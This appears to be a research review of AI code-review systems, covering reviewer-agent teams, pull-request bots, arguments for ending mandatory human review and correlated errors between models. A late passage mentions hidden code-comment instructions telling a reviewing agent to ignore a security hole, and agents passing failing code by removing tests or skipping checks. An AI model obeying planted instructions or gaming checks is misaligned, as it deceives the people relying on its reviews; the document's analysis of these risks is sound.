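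Adversarial Review did worse than plain Claude Code on an issue in astropy, an astronomy library. The issue asked for one new option, and plain Claude Code added it in 24 lines that passed the tests. Under Adversarial Review, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a separate reading function, and the critic did not object that this was outside the request. The writer then added a function and removed an existing setting, and the patch failed. Qiu and Gill suggest adding a critic that checks scope.

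### Reviewers built on other models

Every agent in these experiments ran Sonnet 4.5, so Qiu and Gill tested fresh-context review but not cross-model review. The argument for using a different model follows from Yan's account of the sources of bias. A new session removes the bias that comes from the writer's context, but two copies of one model still share whatever bias came from their training. A model from another developer may have different blind spots. Researchers can directly measure how often two models miss the same defect, and an experiment that paired Claude with Codex provides evidence on whether the resulting code is more correct.

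Cognition has run Claude and GPT models together in its products, with one able to consult the other. Yan reports gains on the hardest problems but gives no figures. He attributes the gains to some models being better at debugging and others at writing tests or interpreting images.

Cognition had less success when it let a cheap model ask an expensive one for help. Its SWE-1.5 could consult Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it was poor at recognising when it needed help and what to ask. A review pass can avoid the first problem by making the consultation compulsory, which Yan also suggests. A stronger reviewer may help a weaker writer, because Olausson and colleagues found that a stronger model's explanations of bugs improved a weaker model's repairs. But in Yan's experience, the weaker model still has to make good use of the advice.

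### One reviewer or a team of specialists

*When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against large teams of reviewer agents. It compares two multi-agent reviewers with single-agent versions of the same systems on 328 Java patches, using GPT-4o-mini throughout so that only the arrangement of agents differs.

The first pair was based on Hydra Reviewer, a system with 18 agents. Each agent looks for one kind of problem, such as poor naming or redundant code, and another model merges their comments. The single-agent version put all 18 sets of instructions into one prompt. In the second pair, the agents could use tools to look up surrounding code and detect faults. The multi-agent version had six specialized agents that passed control to one another, while the single-agent version gave one agent all the tools.

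Language models then judged the comments. A comment counted as "valid" if it explicitly asked for a change that would improve the patch.

| Reviewer | Fully accurate | Partly accurate | Valid | Average tokens per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra Reviewer, 18 agents | 48.6% | 21.0% | 89.3% | 47,222 |
| Same instructions, one agent | 55.8% | 15.4% | 94.7% | 1,610 |
| Six agents with tools | 74.9% | 11.0% | 79.6% | 35,031 |
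| One agent with all the tools | 63.6% | 25.7% | 97.8% | 3,667 |

Hydra Reviewer used 29 times as many tokens as its single-agent version and did worse on every measure except the share of partly accurate comments. When another system acted on the comments, the patches it revised using Hydra Reviewer's comments had significantly more problems in 15 of the 18 categories.

The second pair's results are closer. The six agents' comments were fully accurate more often, by 11 percentage points, which Li and colleagues describe as only a slight difference. But the single agent's comments were wholly wrong less often (10.7% against 14.1%) and asked for a useful change far more often. The resulting patches were about equally good. The six agents used nearly ten times as many tokens, which is hard to justify on these results.

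The study has clear limits. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and its judges were also language models. Their counts of problems in revised patches agreed only moderately to strongly with those of two experienced developers. The study did not measure recall, so a team got no direct credit for finding more of the real faults. In the second pair, giving each agent only one specialised tool may also have held the team back.

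These results are compatible with Qiu and Gill's. Hydra Reviewer's agents check only that their own comments stay on their assigned subjects, so no agent has the job of challenging another's claims. In both studies, dividing the review among more agents did little by itself. Qiu and Gill's results suggest that having one agent check another's evidence is a better use of the extra tokens, though nobody has yet compared the two approaches with the same number of tokens.

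### When extra agents pay for themselves

On SWE-bench Verified, Adversarial Review used enough extra tokens across 500 issues for about 1,750 more plain attempts. It resolved 18 more issues, so each additional resolved issue took roughly as many tokens as 97 plain attempts. That could still be worthwhile if a wrong patch would overcharge thousands of customers, but not for a throwaway script.

Qiu and Gill recommend their procedure for complex repositories and for bugs whose cause is hard to locate. The review may achieve nothing on easy tasks, and it may encourage unnecessary edits on narrow ones, as it did with astropy. They propose using the reviewers only when the writer is uncertain or the patch touches high-risk code. The high-risk trigger looks more dependable, because SWE-1.5 was bad at judging when it needed help. A team can list high-risk files, such as those that handle payments,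 and run the full procedure on every change to them.

As models improve, the tasks that justify using a reviewer also change. Anthropic first ran its system with Claude Opus 4.5, asking for a tool for making simple video games. A single agent built a tool whose games did not work. The full system, which also had a planning agent and attempted a much larger product, produced working games but cost more than 20 times as much. With Opus 4.6, the developers found that the writer could handle many tasks that had previously needed an evaluator, so they replaced the evaluation after each stage with one at the end of the build. The evaluator was still useful on the hardest parts. In a music-production program that cost $124 to build, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

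## Pull-request review bots and the case for replacing human inspection

The reviewers described so far work alongside the agent that writes a change. A review bot serves the project that receives the change and reviews each new pull request, whoever wrote it. One researcher argues that maintainers could stop reviewing most changes themselves.

### From an opened pull request to a posted comment

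When someone opens a pull request, the code-hosting site notifies the bot, which downloads the diff. For the discount change, the diff is 14 new lines in two files.

The bot then gathers context from outside the diff. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes a redesign that lets its bot explore the repository and read linked issues. That context could be enough for it to find both faults in the discount change. GitHub says the redesign increased positive feedback from developers by 8.1%.

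Many bots also run linters and security scanners and give the results to the model. These tools apply fixed rules, so they reliably catch what the rules describe, such as an unused variable or an exposed password. They usually miss a mistaken `<` in a date comparison, because no ordinary rule forbids that operator there.

CodeRabbit, a specialised review bot, also runs scripts while it checks a change. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, classified 35,248 of its comments on pull requests from five coding agents. Depending on the agent, between 10% and 20% of the comments reported on scripts that CodeRabbit had run.

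Next, the model drafts its comments. CodeRabbit labels most of them as a "potential issue" (a suspected bug), a "refactor suggestion" (working code that could be better structured) or a "nitpick" (a minor point of style). A perfect review of the discount change would contain one potential issue, about the `<`, and one refactor suggestion, about the duplicated helper.

A filter then removes draft comments that are probably wrong or too trivial to mention. GitHub says Copilot posts nothing in 29% of reviews and averages about five comments per review. A strict filter could also delete a correct comment about the `<` if the model was unsure of it.

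The bot attaches the remaining comments to the relevant lines, often with a suggested fix. Copilot groups repeated instances of the same error into one comment, and developers can apply several fixes at once. In Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data, half of CodeRabbit's first reviews arrived within 7 minutes of the pull request opening, and half of Copilot's arrived within about 18 minutes.

Finally, the bot's makers use developers' responses to improve it. GitHub tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions and whether developers resolve the flagged problems before merging. Copilot can also store a pattern it flagged in one review and use it in later ones. These signals show which comments developers find useful, which are not always the correct ones, since a developer in a hurry might give an accurate comment a thumbs-down.

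### Anthropic's Code Review

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a slower and more expensive bot. The company had released it as a research preview by April, when InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* (2026) covered it. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, with more agents assigned to large or complex changes than to trivial ones. The system then checks each suspected bug to remove false alarms and ranks the rest by severity. It posts one overview comment, plus comments on individual lines. Anthropic leaves the decision to approve a pull request to people.

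All the published figures come from Anthropic and describe its own use of the system on nearly every internal pull request. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. The system reports problems in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, at an average of 7.5 each. It reports problems in 31% of those with fewer than 50 changed lines, like the discount change, where the average is 0.5 per pull request.

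Anthropic also says its engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Precision would be above 99% if they checked every finding and marked every wrong one, but engineers can ignore a wrong one without marking it. The figure does not measure recall.

Before Anthropic introduced the system, 16% of its pull requests received substantive review comments, and now 54% do. The company does not separate comments by people from comments by the bot, so the increase could come entirely from the bot. Its best evidence that the bot is useful is a single case, in which the bot flagged as critical a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken authentication for a live service. The engineer said they would not have caught the problem alone.

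### How much reviewing the bots do

GitHub made Copilot code review generally available in April 2025 (*Copilot code review now generally available*, 2025). GitHub says use has since grown tenfold and the tool now accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site. Over 12,000 organisations run it automatically on every pull request. These are GitHub's own figures for its product, and they do not measure how often anyone read the comments.

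Selvanayagam and Ghaleb measured how often bots review code that agents wrote. They searched records of public GitHub activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 and identified 2.83 million pull requests by coding agents. Of these, 248,641 had at least one review by an AI product. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of them, and a different product reviewed 45,269. (The two groups overlap, because 4,773 pull requests had both kinds of review.)

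The mix depends heavily on which agent wrote the code:

| Agent that wrote the pull request | Reviewed by the same product | Reviewed by another product |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 166,442 | 7,515 |
| OpenAI Codex | 37,247 | 31,601 |
| Devin | 3,811 | 1,171 |
| Cursor | 0 | 2,309 |
| Claude Code | 10 | 2,042 |

Copilot reviewing Copilot's code makes up 80% of the same-product group. That probably has more to do with how GitHub has connected its own tools than with developers deciding that Copilot is the best reviewer of its own code.

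These counts are lower bounds. The researchers recognised an agent by its signature, either standard text it leaves in a pull request or an account its maker controls. Some agents leave no signature, and developers can delete the signatures of others. The researchers also excluded 1.7 million possible agent pull requests, nearly all because the only evidence was the branch name, which users can choose freely. The counts don't include private repositories. The share of agent pull requests with an AI review, 8.8%, could be too high or too low, because missing signatures lower both the number of agent pull requests counted and the number of those found to have an AI review.

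The dataset cannot be used to measure how often a model reviews its own code, because it records products rather than models. One product can run several models, and different products can run the same one. If a developer used a Claude model in Cursor and Claude Code reviewed the result, the dataset would record two products even if a single model had done both jobs. The dataset also cannot be used to measure how often bots have replaced people, because the researchers collected only reviews by AI products, and a person may have reviewed the same pull requests.

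### The argument for ending mandatory human review

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents can now meet every goal of code review at lower cost, and that requiring a person to review each change has become a mistake.

Monperrus thinks the common arrangement, in which agents write code and people check it, is a dead end. On his account, agents let each developer produce more code, but a person can read no more of it than before. If every change still needs human approval, the queue grows until reviewers start approving whatever looks tidy and passes its tests. Review then causes delays and takes up working hours without providing the assurance it is supposed to.

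He also thinks agents are better placed to review code. A person usually reads a diff on a screen, while an agent can load the whole file, the test suite, the project's documentation and the history of every function the change touches. It does not get tired, so its scrutiny is the same at any hour. It can also fix what it finds. On the discount change, a human reviewer would comment on the `<` and wait for a reply, whereas a reviewer agent could correct the line and test it straight away.

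Review also spreads knowledge among colleagues, as Bacchelli and Bird found at Microsoft. Monperrus proposes that agents write explanations and update documentation whenever someone merges a change. He accepts that teams would lose some informal conversation and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it.

Under his proposal, people would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and code that a named person must legally answer for. They would also step in when an agent reports that it is unsure. For ordinary features, bug fixes and refactoring, an agent's approval would be enough.

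Monperrus presents no new experiment, and the evidence he cites is strongest on how much time review takes. Earlier research found that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it. His main evidence of agents' ability is the rise in SWE-bench scores, from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But SWE-bench tests whether an agent can write a patch that passes the tests, not whether it can review one. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed, so an agent that approved every passing patch would be a poor substitute for them.

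Other parts of the argument describe what an agent could do, which may not be what it does in practice. The three agents that Yang and colleagues tested had access to whole repositories but recovered less than 4% of reviewers' concerns about instruction files. Monperrus also calls agent reviews instantaneous and deterministic, but Anthropic's take 20 minutes on average, and a language model can return different comments on the same diff.

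### What happened when one company doubled its output

The claim that human review cannot keep up has better support. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, the number of pull requests opened per developer was about twice what it had been in early 2025, and the company attributed roughly 90% of pull requests to AI.

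Total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The company filled most of the gap with bots:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Throughout the study, the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have done as much close reviewing as before and approved much of the extra code without it.

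This pattern fits Monperrus's prediction that mandatory human review becomes a formality. The quality measures also seem to support his case. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures would miss many faults. Nobody would reverse the discount change because of its duplicated helper, and customers who paid full price on 30 June might never complain. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse.

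The figures come from one company, which set no limit on spending for AI tools and had many new repositories. They describe how review changed there, but they cannot show whether the code would have been better if more people had read it.

### Are people checking agents' code less carefully?

A reviewer might also relax after seeing many good pull requests from an agent. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in public projects between January and July 2025.

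The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. In the same repositories, approval of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

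Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, mainly because approvals rose as comments fell. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, because reviewers have less to say about a good change. The agents received updates during those months, and the researchers had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. Also, while 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so.

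In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a follow-up study of the same data, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) found that reviewers wrote fewer comments as approvals rose, but the comments stayed about as long, as technical and as likely to ask for a specific change. The researchers had expected them to become vaguer.

Studies also disagree on how often people review agents' pull requests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) used the dataset behind both habituation studies and found that most agent pull requests received no review, and that the reviews they did get usually came from another AI agent. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones.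 The earlier result may therefore describe a short period when projects were still deciding how to treat agents' code.

In 40.1% of the agent pull requests that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. Agents' code gets more independent human review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

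Comment counts present a similar difficulty. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people were leaving fewer comments per thousand changed lines in open-source repositories from 224 organisations working on AI. The decline occurred in pull requests with and without signs of AI use. Larger changes could explain some of it, because reviewers rarely write ten times as many comments on a change that is ten times as long.

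The strongest evidence that human review is thinning comes from He and colleagues, who attribute it to workload. The evidence that reviewers have become complacent is suggestive at best.

### The case for keeping a person in charge

GitHub holds that the developer who presses "Merge" is accountable for the code, even if a model wrote all of it. This is a position on responsibility, so no benchmark score could refute it. Accountability also gives developers a reason to investigate changes that look odd, since they will have to explain any outage, and colleagues know whom to ask when a change fails. A review bot bears no consequences if it approves a change that overcharges customers. Monperrus concedes that legal and organisational rules assume a named human decision-maker and that automated approval leaves a gap when a change causes harm.

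But responsibility for a change does not guarantee that anyone has read it. At the company He and colleagues studied, people signed off on about half of all pull requests without commenting. A company could also make one engineer responsible for the whole automated pipeline, much as someone is already responsible for its test system. The accountability argument shows that a person must be responsible for the decision, but it would take further argument to show that this person should inspect every diff.

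Some of that support comes from what people know about the purpose of a change. An agent can check the expiry rule in the discount change because the rule is in the request. Suppose the shop's support team had also promised customers that codes would work until midnight in their own time zone, and nobody had written this down. A colleague might remember the promise, but an agent couldn't find it by searching the repository. GitHub puts choosing between competing designs and deciding whether to build a feature at all in the same category.

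Monperrus makes an exception here and would keep human oversight of changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent can see. The disagreement is therefore partly about how common such changes are, and none of these studies has counted them. The exception is also hard to apply in advance, because an agent that can't see a requirement has no basis for flagging the change as uncertain.

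He has a less convincing answer to the objection that only people can judge whether a change suits the rest of the system. His examples include whether new code duplicates existing code. He replies that teams should settle such matters in design documents and separate architecture reviews, since reviewers of individual changes mostly comment on surface problems. But no design document would mention a two-line rounding helper. The duplication first appears in the diff, so whoever reviews the diff has to find it. That reviewer could be an agent, if it reliably searches for existing code.

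Automated approval also creates new risks. Someone could hide an instruction to ignore a security hole in a code comment that the reviewing agent reads, and Monperrus acknowledges that no complete defence exists. GitHub warns that coding agents sometimes get failing code through by removing tests or skipping checks, and Monperrus's pipeline would rely on the results of those checks. A team can reduce this second risk by preventing agents from editing the test configuration, but someone has to decide when an exception is justified.

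Monperrus also recognises that a model may miss the same faults when reviewing code as when writing it. He recommends several reviewers built on different models, which would help only to the extent that those models make different mistakes.

### Where practitioners stand

Agarwal and colleagues collected blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review, used language models to identify the claims in a sample of 3,100 of them from 2025 and 2026, and built a map of what practitioners think causes what. The map is good evidence of what people argue about, but not of who is right, and it doesn't measure what share of developers support either side. The sources include companies selling review tools, and enthusiastic early users are probably overrepresented.

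Practitioners broadly share Monperrus's premise that agents produce code faster than people can review it. Many describe reviewers skimming or burning out as a result. They also say that polished code makes reviewers less suspicious, and that code is hard to judge when nobody can explain why it was written that way.

Opinions differ on how automated review affects quality and security. Supporters say bots catch real defects, including some that span several files. Critics say bots comment on style, miss serious problems and raise confident false alarms. There is more agreement that full automation would speed up merging but weaken shared knowledge of the code. Some worry that this knowledge would also weaken if people stayed involved but checked only the results.

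Surveys suggest that most reviewers still want a person to be responsible for the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. They valued clear statements of who owned a change, and cared more about independent reasoning than about tests or explanations. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 59.5% of reviewers described safeguards they required before starting a review, such as a human rationale, disclosure of AI use or a clear human owner. Only 9% described using AI to help sort or pre-review pull requests. These findings are self-reported, and rising approval rates in public projects suggest that wary reviewers do not always reject AI-written code.

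A common compromise among practitioners is to require human approval only for changes that could do serious damage, which is close to what Monperrus proposes. They expect this to reduce delays, whereas requiring it for every change would increase them. But it is hard to decide which changes are risky, and size is a poor guide. The change that would have broken authentication at Anthropic was one line long, and the discount change is 14 lines long but determines what customers pay.

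## Whether the writer and the reviewer miss the same defects

Monperrus's proposal for reviewers built on different models depends on those models missing different defects.

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, argues that a reviewing model often misses the same defects as the model that wrote the code. Zietsman claims both that a reviewer without an outside standard can only check code against itself and that related models fail together. A team could fix either problem and still have the other, so the claims need separate evidence.

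### Checking code against itself

A reviewer that isn't given the request can't detect that the `<` in the discount change is wrong. Switching to another company's model doesn't help, because that model isn't given the request either.

Zietsman tested this in three small experiments. Each used five Python functions with one planted bug apiece, and a model reviewed every function five times without a specification. The first set contained textbook mistakes, such as an off-by-one error in page numbering, and Claude found all of them every time. Zietsman concludes that familiar bugs are not blind spots and narrows the claim to bugs that depend on specialist knowledge.

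The five bugs in the second set broke industry conventions. At first the functions' descriptions stated the conventions, so Claude only had to compare the code with its description. Zietsman noticed this and replaced the descriptions with neutral ones. Claude still found three bugs every time and a fourth in four reviews out of five. It never found the fifth, in a function that estimated interest rates linearly where bond markets use a logarithmic method. All five reviews of that function raised an unrelated concern about sorting and called the code correct.

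The third set went to four reviewers. The table shows how many of the five reviews found each bug.

| Planted bug | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserve | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the "gas day" in energy trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit of a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
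| Electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

None of these four models caught the bug in the medical rule, which supports the sceptics. The fuel bug, which swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft, supports mixing models. Claude wrongly identified the swapped times as the official rule in all five reviews, while Gemini caught the error every time. The two Claude models also differed on the ship number, so models from the same family do not always miss the same defects.

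The experiments used fifteen bugs that one researcher selected to test a hypothesis, so they can't show how common any of this is. They also measure what each reviewer knows, which isn't quite the same as whether the writer and reviewer miss the same defects. The bugs were planted, so no model had overlooked them while writing the code.

### Specifications first, model review for the rest

Zietsman's remedy is to write down the expected behaviour in a form that a computer can run. For the discount change, it might look like this:

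```
Given a 10% discount code that expires on 30 June
And a basket worth 50.00
When a customer uses the code on 30 June
Then the customer pays 45.00
```

A testing tool can turn each line of the scenario into a step and run them all as a test. The draft code would fail this test before any model had reviewed it. Other deterministic checks, which give the same result every time, run next. A model then reviews only what those checks can't cover.

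Scenarios like this caught every bug they were run against in the experiments, but Zietsman had written each one to target a known bug. A team writing scenarios in advance has to think of the 30 June case without knowing the bug, and it has to get the rule right. If an agent misreads the request and bases the scenario on that misreading, the code will pass, much as GPT-5-mini's wrong fixes passed its own tests. Zietsman therefore leaves it to people to judge whether a scenario describes what they want.

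The bigger limit is that taste is hard to specify. The duplicated helper, `_round_to_cents`, would satisfy any scenario about prices. The shop could add an automatic rule that all rounding must go through `shop/money.py`, but somebody would have to think of it first. Zietsman lists other problems that such rules tend to miss: departures from an unwritten design, half-finished moves to a new structure, and abstractions left over from abandoned features. Rules about whether a name is clear or a function does too much are even harder to write.

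Zietsman would give this work to model reviewers, provided they can read the whole codebase. That is slightly awkward for the argument, because these are the matters with the weakest outside standard to judge against. Existing code can supply part of that standard, since a reviewer that finds `to_cents` can compare the new helper with it. But Zietsman concedes that no controlled study has isolated this class of defect, so the proposed division of labour is largely untested.

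Some evidence supports combining fixed rules with model review. In *Beyond Blind Spots* (2026), Fandina, Farchi and colleagues at IBM seeded errors in 100 programs written in COBOL, an old business language that is scarce in training data. Four model reviewers found between about 45% and 63% of the errors by themselves. When the team put the findings of a rule-based checker into the prompt, the best reviewer reached 74%. The true shares are probably lower, because the team counted only errors that the checker or the unaided model had found.

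Including the checker's findings in the prompt may also have made the models overlook other problems. The models repeated only about 45% to 70% of the problems they had found without those findings. Some of that loss could be ordinary variation between runs, which the researchers didn't measure. A cautious team could run the model both with and without the checker's findings and keep the problems found in either run.

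### What correlated misses cost

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share `m` of the defects. If their misses are independent, the share that both miss is `m × m`, or `m²`. Call the actual share that both miss `J`. The correlation `r` between their misses is the excess over `m²`, divided by the largest excess possible:

`r = (J − m²) / (m − m²)`

The denominator is the same as `m(1 − m)`, so rearranging gives:

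`J = m² + r·m(1 − m)`

With illustrative numbers, if each reviewer misses 40% of the defects, then:

| Correlation `r` | Both miss | Second reviewer adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 12% |
| 1 | 40% | nothing |

The second reviewer's contribution shrinks in proportion to the correlation. At `r = 0.5`, a full second review gives the team half the benefit of an independent one.

A positive correlation doesn't prove that two models share a bias, because some defects are hard for everyone to catch. It's realistic to hope for a lower `r`, but probably not for zero.

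The reviewer's ability also matters. Suppose the second reviewer misses only 20% of defects, but its misses still have a correlation of 0.5 with the first reviewer's. Under the formula for unequal reviewers, both miss about 18% of defects, close to the 16% for an independent reviewer of ordinary ability. A team that switches to a stronger model may therefore credit better results to a fresh perspective when the new model is simply better at reviewing.

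### Shared wrong answers across 350 models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how often models make the same mistakes, covering more than 350 models. Much of its data comes from two public leaderboards, where models had answered thousands of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

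On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, hosted by Hugging Face, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company matched modestly more often. With accuracy held constant, the difference was about 2 percentage points on HELM and nearly 7 on Hugging Face, where a shared architecture added about 8 more. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies, which makes it harder to find two reviewers that are both excellent and independent. One pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, matched on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

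Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement between models, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Some of the apparent errors may also not be errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions in MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000, on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer marked wrong. It attributes this kind of agreement to flaws in the test.

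The 60% can't be used as `r` in the formula either. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas `r` depends on how often both are wrong together. Two models could rarely fail on the same question but still choose the same wrong answer whenever they did. Code review is also an open-ended search rather than a choice among four options.

The finding that applies best to code review comes from Kim and colleagues, who used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The grading model gave too much credit to less accurate models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A reviewer that also read "up to and including" as "before" would approve the discount change for the same reason. The study used multiple-choice questions, so it can't show how often this happens with real code.

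### Whether models favour their own work

A model might also review code too leniently because it wrote that code. The usual source for this worry is *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), in which GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compared summaries of news articles without being told who had written them. All three tended to prefer their own summaries to those by people or the other models.

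GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing better, their preference for it grew roughly in proportion. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as theirs, even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

A model may prefer its own summary because that summary is better, and Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for quality. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether something other than quality or self-preference could explain such choices. They took questions that a model had got wrong and measured how strongly it preferred its own wrong answer to a better one. Then they replaced its answer with another model's equally wrong answer to the same question.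 If the model favoured that answer nearly as much, self-preference could not be the main reason for its choice.

Across 16 models and nine sets of tasks, including one of Python problems, uncertainty about hard questions explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance once this uncertainty was accounted for, but some bias remained.

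The retest is more relevant to code review than the original. A reviewer normally reads one draft instead of choosing between rivals, and in a new session it isn't told who wrote the code. Favouritism is therefore a weak reason to avoid fresh-context review. But the retest also points to the concern that the problems a model gets wrong are often the ones it is worst at judging, so its own mistakes may be unusually hard for it to catch even without favouritism.

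### Testing a second model on 150 planted errors

The most direct comparison of fresh-context and cross-model review is *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). It used 30 artefacts written in Korean by Claude Opus 4.6: ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. Song tested ten review arrangements and ran each three times on every artefact, for 900 sessions in total. A program then matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors by location and keywords.

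The table gives the main results. Song averaged precision, recall and F1 over sessions. The reviewers in the last four rows saw only the artefact.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Opus 4.6, second pass in the same session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Opus 4.6, fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
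| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

A fresh session scored 1.5 points higher than the original session, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.4's lead over the fresh session wasn't significant either. Of the nine arrangements that Song compared with the fresh session, only the second pass in the same session differed significantly, and it was worse.

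Some reviewers also received the original request. GPT-5.4 scored about the same with it, and Opus 4.6 in a new session scored lower (23.8%), though not significantly. This is weak evidence against giving reviewers the request, because they were not told to check whether the artefact met it. Whether something like the `<` in the discount change is a fault depends on what was requested.

One fresh-context review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh-context reviews found 64 (42.7%), a significant difference (p = 0.006). But in the 29 artefacts where every session had worked, the mixed pair found 56.6% of the errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4%, a gap that could easily be chance.

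The experiment can't separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a stronger one. In the run behind the 56.7% figure, GPT-5.4 found 64 errors, while the three fresh-context runs found 56, 37 and 29. Replacing one of the weaker runs with GPT-5.4 would have helped even if the two models had the same blind spots. The 56.7% also comes from one of the luckier combinations of runs. The lowest mixed pair reached 44.7%, which was still above the best pair of fresh-context reviews.

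In that run, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 missed the same 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected from independent reviewers with the same miss rates. The correlation between their misses was about 0.31. Of the errors found by at least one of two fresh Opus 4.6 sessions, both sessions found 52% on average. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the figure was 46%. By this measure, changing the model made the reviews only a little less alike.

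### How much weight Song's results can bear

Only a third of the artefacts were code, and the pattern reversed on those. Opus 4.6 in a fresh session had the highest F1 on code at 40.7%, while GPT-5.4 reached 29.8% when given the same material and 37.2% when also given the request. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored above 40% and Opus 4.6 scored 24.5%. Song did not test these differences for significance, and ten artefacts per category is a very small sample. The headline figure for pairs combines all three categories, so the tutorial results may contribute more to it than the code results.

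Song is the sole author, and the records have serious gaps. Song has no raw model output for the Opus 4.6 reviews, only files that another Claude session transcribed. In one same-session run, 92% of the comments appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Song excluded that run, along with 14 failed sessions, and describes the remaining Opus records as unverified. GPT-5.4 could read files in its working directory, and nobody recorded which directory that was. None of its comments mention the answer files, which suggests that it didn't read them but doesn't prove it. In one of Zietsman's experiments, Gemini did open the specification files before answering, so Zietsman had to rerun the experiment.

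The matching program is another weak point. It compared keywords with Korean descriptions, so the 20 of 30 fresh-context reviews in the first run that were in English may have received too little credit. It could also credit a comment just for being on the right line, and it counted any real but unplanted fault as a false alarm.

Two earlier papers by Song show how fragile such results are. The first version of *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reported that reviewing in a fresh session clearly beat reviewing in the original one. That advantage came from the first of three runs, and the corrected version withdraws the claim. It still reports that a second review does better in a fresh session (F1 of 28.6% against 21.7%), though the two conditions also differed in language.

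*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) used the same artefacts to test repeated review. After an initial fresh-context review, the reviewer questioned a separate session acting as the author, then a new reviewer read the artefact and the answers. Average recall rose from 53% to 61%, but unmatched comments rose from 5.2 to 8.5 per artefact, and F1 fell from 0.376 to 0.303. *When Does a Second Model Help?* describes this as no improvement in recall, which doesn't fit these figures. Some later comments criticised the author's answers and ignored the artefact.

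A single fresh-context review scored 0.376 in this paper but 0.286 in *Cross-Context Review*. Song attributes the difference to a revised matching program rather than better reviews. The 0.090 difference is six times the gap between fresh-context review and self-review.

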